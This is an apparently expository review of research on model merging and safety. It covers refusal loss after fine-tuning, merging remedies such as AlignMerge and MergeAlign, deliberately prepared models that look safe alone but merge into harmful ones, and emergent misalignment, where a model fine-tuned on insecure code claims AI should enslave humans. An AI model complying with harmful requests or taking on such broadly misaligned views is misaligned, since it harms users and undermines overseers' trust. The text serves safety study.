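Farn and colleagues tried nine values of α and kept the one with the best task score on validation data without checking safety, which is risky. On the medical task, a mix along an arc scored 57.9, half a point above the straight-line mix in the table, but it gave harmful answers to 24.3% of the instructions, compared with 4.1% for the straight line. Arcs and straight lines between such closely related models are almost the same, so the difference probably arose because the two searches settled on different values of α. The quadratic formulas predict this problem, because near the fine-tuned model the choice of α barely affects the task loss but strongly affects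 the OOD harm.

The comparison with other remedies is less convincing. After the reasoning task, Llama gave harmful answers to 30.7% of the instructions when trained with weight decay, which shrinks the added weights a little at each training step, and 12.4% without it. But at the paper's learning rate, 500 steps of even the strongest setting would shrink LoRA's added matrices by at most 2.5%. Such a small change is unlikely to have caused the difference, so the runs may have differed in some other way. The test also doesn't show how mixing compares with weight decay strong enough to change the weights substantially.

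All the harmful instructions were direct requests, so the results don't cover jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). The mix must also include the safety-trained model. Hu and colleagues instead mixed chat models with their base models, and scores on a toxicity test fell toward the base model's level.

### Later repairs

More recent methods use safety-trained models in the merge. *SafeMERGE* (2025) mixes in a safety-aligned model only in layers where the fine-tuned model departs from safe behaviour, which should leave more of the fine-tuning intact. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) introduces MergeAlign, which interpolates between a task vector for a subject and one for safety training. MergeAlign made Llama-3 models specialized in medicine and finance substantially safer, with little or no loss of performance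 on tests of those subjects.

A merged model can keep refusing harmful requests but lose another safety ability. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged two versions of a 1-billion-weight Gemma model, one trained to refuse jailbreaks and the other to classify how harmful a request is. With four merging methods, the merged models still refused 81 to 85% of the jailbreaks, but their accuracy at classifying harm was at most 12.9%. Choudhary and colleagues link this collapse to a large difference in scale between the two task vectors. The same condition damaged merges of CLIP models when one vector was several times longer than the rest.

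### Can safe models merge into an unsafe one?

In theory, merging models that each refuse a request can produce a model that complies with it, and the risk is greater for task arithmetic than for averaging. Suppose the starting model θ₀ scores refusing the request 3 points higher than complying. Fine-tuning on each of four harmless tasks lowers this margin by 1, so each fine-tuned model still refuses with a margin of 2. If the scores are linear in the weights, the average of the four models also has a margin of 2. Adding all four task vectors to θ₀ at full strength lowers the margin by 4, to −1, so the merged model complies.

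If scores are linear in the weights, a weight average therefore refuses every request that all the averaged models refuse. If even one of them complies, the average may comply too, because one very unsafe model can outweigh several safe ones, just as one confidently wrong classifier can outweigh several correct ones. Real networks' scores are not linear in their weights, so their average may comply even with a request that every model refuses.

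Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, cite work by Hammoud and colleagues as evidence that merging individually safe models can produce a highly misaligned one. But they summarize that work's main conclusion as "one bad model spoils the bunch", which is a different and less surprising claim. One bad model can spoil even a plain average of linear models, whereas safe models can produce a misaligned merge only if the models are non-linear or the coefficients are large.

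Merging safe models can produce an unsafe one, but the clearest example was deliberate. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports harmful response rates of up to 85.4% after merging models prepared to look safe separately. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) merged every pair from a pool of five ordinary task models, for two sizes of Llama 2, and the merged models gave no harmful answers to a standard set of direct requests. A survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), warns that merged models may behave unsafely in ways the original models don't. The deliberate case makes it sensible to test merged models, but these papers give little evidence that harmless fine-tunes often combine into an unsafe model by accident.

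### AlignMerge

Roy and colleagues propose a method called AlignMerge, which limits how far a merge can move in directions that matter for safety. Let u be the total change from the safety-trained model θ₀. AlignMerge chooses u to minimize

Σλ_k‖u − τ_k‖²_G + μ‖Pu‖²_F + ν[max(0, A_min − A(θ₀ + u))]².

The first term keeps the merged model near the fine-tuned models, with distance measured by the Fisher matrix G at θ₀. In the second term, P keeps only the part of u that lies in safety-relevant directions, and F measures how sensitive safety behaviour is to movement there. The third term applies only if an alignment score A falls below a chosen minimum, such as 90% of the starting model's score. The constants μ and ν set the strength of the two penalties.

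Without the penalties, the best u is Σλ_kτ_k, the ordinary weight average, because the same matrix G applies to every model and cancels. If the directions don't interact, the second term shrinks the average in the safety-relevant directions by the same formula as a KL penalty, and leaves the other directions at full size. Mixing with θ₀ would shrink all directions equally, so AlignMerge should lose less performance on the new tasks for the same protection, provided it identifies the right directions.

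The alignment score A measures how cleanly the model's internal representations of safe and unsafe prompts fall into separate clusters. It doesn't depend on what the model writes, so a model might tell the two kinds of prompt apart and still comply with the unsafe ones. The minimum for A is also a soft constraint, because a merge can fall below it if the other terms improve enough. That makes "invariant", the word Roy and colleagues use for alignment under their method, too strong.

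The AlignMerge experiments combined safety-trained models with task specialists in five model families. AlignMerge had better alignment scores, lower toxicity and better alignment ratings from a language-model judge than the other merging methods tested, including TIES and SafeMERGE. It also matched or exceeded the best specialist on reasoning, instruction-following and helpfulness. The toxicity results and the judge's ratings are more useful evidence than the alignment score, because the method optimizes that score directly. Dropping the second term increased movement in the safety-relevant directions, and dropping the third led to more violations of the minimum, but both results are close to what the terms' definitions imply.

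### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on bad examples in one narrow subject can also make it behave harmfully or with hostility when asked about unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of general questions, for example by claiming that AI should enslave humans, whereas the original model never did. Fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had explicitly requested, had no such effect.

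Emergent misalignment is different from the loss of refusals. Betley and colleagues found that the models trained on insecure code usually still refused explicitly harmful requests. Models trained to comply with such requests did so without becoming broadly misaligned. A test of refusals can therefore miss emergent misalignment.

Changing the training schedule doesn't seem to separate the narrow behaviour from broad misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that broad misalignment usually increased as the loss on the narrow training data fell. They varied the learning-rate schedule when training on risky financial advice, but found no run that learned the advice equally well while staying meaningfully better aligned elsewhere.

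### One misaligned parent or two

Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, tested what merging does to each behaviour separately. They used four publicly released LoRA adapters, the sets of added weights that LoRA trains. Two had learned bad medical advice and two had learned risky financial advice, with one of each for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An adapter is a task vector of restricted form, and they mixed adapters as

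(1 − λ) · misaligned adapter + λ · partner,

where λ is the partner's share. In most tests they first rescaled the partner to the same size as the misaligned adapter in each part of the network.

Eight questions from the adapter's subject measured the trained behaviour, and eight general questions measured the emergent behaviour. The subject questions closely followed the general ones. For example, "I feel bored" became a question about being bored in a hospital. A language model judged whether each coherent answer was misaligned.

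Results for the emergent behaviour differed greatly depending on whether the merge partner was misaligned or benign. In the misaligned case, the medical and financial adapters were merged with each other, and 100% means the average of their two rates, weighted by each adapter's share of the merge. In the benign case, 100% appears to mean the original adapter's rate.

| Partner's share λ | Qwen, misaligned partner | Qwen, benign partner | Llama, misaligned partner | Llama, benign partner |
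|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89% | 78% | 92% | 77% |
| 0.2 | 91% | 62% | 86% | 45% |
| 0.3 | 83% | 37% | 88% | 19% |
| 0.4 | 96% | 10% | 83% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 1% | 92% | 1% |
| 0.6 | 96% | 0% | 91% | 0% |

The two misaligned parents had learned different subjects, so each trained behaviour came from only one of them, but both had acquired the same broad misalignment. Merging them kept 83 to 96% of that misalignment. When a misaligned model was merged with a benign one, misalignment fell much faster than it would have if each answer had come from one of the two models chosen at random, which would have left 50% at an even mix.

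The trained behaviour fell more slowly than the broad misalignment, which was a side effect of fine-tuning. Merging the medical adapter on Qwen with a benign partner at λ = 0.4 left 37% of the bad medical advice but only 10% of the broad misalignment. The simplest quadratic formulas predict that 64% and 16% would remain, so both behaviours fell more than predicted, especially the trained one.

Across the four adapters and seven mixing weights, the trained behaviour survived significantly better than the emergent one in 22 of 28 cases, and the reverse never happened. Two other benign partners, tested on Llama, gave the same pattern. The size of the gap varied. When Zhou and Rodolà mixed in random weights instead of a real adapter, the financial adapter on Qwen kept 87% of the emergent behaviour and 88% of the trained one. At the same setting, the medical adapter kept 38% and 67%.

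Without the rescaling, the choice of partner mattered more. A mathematics adapter still produced the gap, but a 10% share of an adapter trained for retrieval eliminated both kinds of misalignment. The merging method also mattered. With a benign partner at λ = 0.1 on Qwen, TIES kept 48% of the emergent behaviour, compared with 85% for plain mixing.

Zhou and Rodolà merged only adapters, not fully fine-tuned models, and studied only four adapters, in two subjects. They wrote the financial questions themselves. Their main tests used about 1,400 judged answers per setting but only eight questions per behaviour, so the results may not hold for other questions. The judging seems sound, since the judge's ratings of misalignment agreed well with a second language model's and matched one human reader's on 90% of 62 answers.

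### Why one scaling factor gives two rates of decay

Mixing multiplies the whole misaligned adapter by 1 − λ, but the trained and emergent behaviours needn't shrink together, because a model's answers don't respond in proportion to its weights. The step from scores to probabilities is enough to show this. Let z be the score for a misaligned answer minus the score for a good one, so that the probability of a misaligned answer is 1/(1 + e^−z). Suppose the adapter raises z from −4 to 2 on questions in its subject and from −6 to −1 on general questions, and that these changes shrink in proportion to the adapter.

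| Share of adapter left | Subject: probability | Share kept | General: probability | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.88 | 100% | 0.27 | 100% |
| 80% | 0.69 | 78% | 0.12 | 44% |
| 60% | 0.40 | 46% | 0.05 | 18% |
| 50% | 0.27 | 31% | 0.03 | 11% |

The trained behaviour starts well above even odds, so it can remain common after z falls somewhat. The emergent behaviour starts below even odds, where each one-point drop in z divides its probability by nearly e. A deep network can widen this difference. For instance, if a behaviour depends on the product of changes in two layers, scaling both changes to 60% leaves 36% of their effect.

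Zhou and Rodolà suggest instead that the adapter stores the trained behaviour more redundantly than the emergent behaviour. To test this, they set random subsets of each adapter's entries to zero, and the trained behaviour survived better in all 30 cases. But deleting entries at random also weakens the whole adapter, and the results look much like those of dilution. Keeping a random 75% of the entries left 48% of the emergent behaviour on Qwen and 36% on Llama, while merging with a benign partner at λ = 0.25 left 51% and 30%. Keeping half the entries left 1% on both models, as did an even mix.

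Their results with DARE are consistent with this. DARE deletes entries at random but enlarges the rest to compensate, and it preserved both behaviours about as well as plain mixing. So the damage in the random-subset test probably came more from shrinking the adapter than from losing particular entries. The order in which the behaviours appear in training is also consistent with a threshold. Betley and colleagues found that a model trained on insecure code learned to write it before broad misalignment became noticeable, so weakening the adapter may remove the behaviours in roughly the reverse order.

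### Which side effects averaging removes

Averaging models removes side effects that the models don't share. The formulas for several task vectors imply this, since harm remains at full size when the vectors are the same in the harmful directions. The two misaligned parents show that this can happen even when the training subjects are different. Averaging with θ₀ repairs refusals because θ₀ doesn't share the damage.

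Merging also failed to create an ability that both parents mostly lacked. Zhou and Rodolà merged two Qwen3-8B adapters trained to answer different kinds of questions about another model's internal activity. They tested whether the merged models could extract a secret word that the other model had learned to conceal, a task that none of the adapters had trained on. An adapter trained on both kinds of questions together succeeded 23.7% of the time. Neither single-task adapter exceeded 9.5%, and no merge of the two exceeded 12.6%. This is some reassurance that merging won't produce every dangerous ability that joint training would, but the deliberately unsafe merges show that it can produce some.

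Safety checks that use only general questions can miss misalignment, because it decays faster there than on the subject the adapter was trained on. Suppose a misaligned adapter gives bad answers to 60% of medical questions and 20% of general ones. With the shares measured on Qwen at λ = 0.4, the merged model would give bad answers to 22% of medical questions and 2% of general ones. Someone who checked 50 answers to general questions would have a 36% chance of finding no bad ones. A developer who merges an adapter of unknown origin should test the merged model on the adapter's training subject as well as on general behaviour.

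It is still unclear whether different harmless fine-tuning tasks weaken refusals in similar ways. Farn and colleagues always mixed one fine-tuned model with θ₀. Averaging the medical, reasoning and coding versions of Llama without θ₀ would test this and require no new training. If the tasks weaken refusals in similar ways, much of the damage should remain in the average. If each task weakens them differently, the average should refuse more often than the models it combines.
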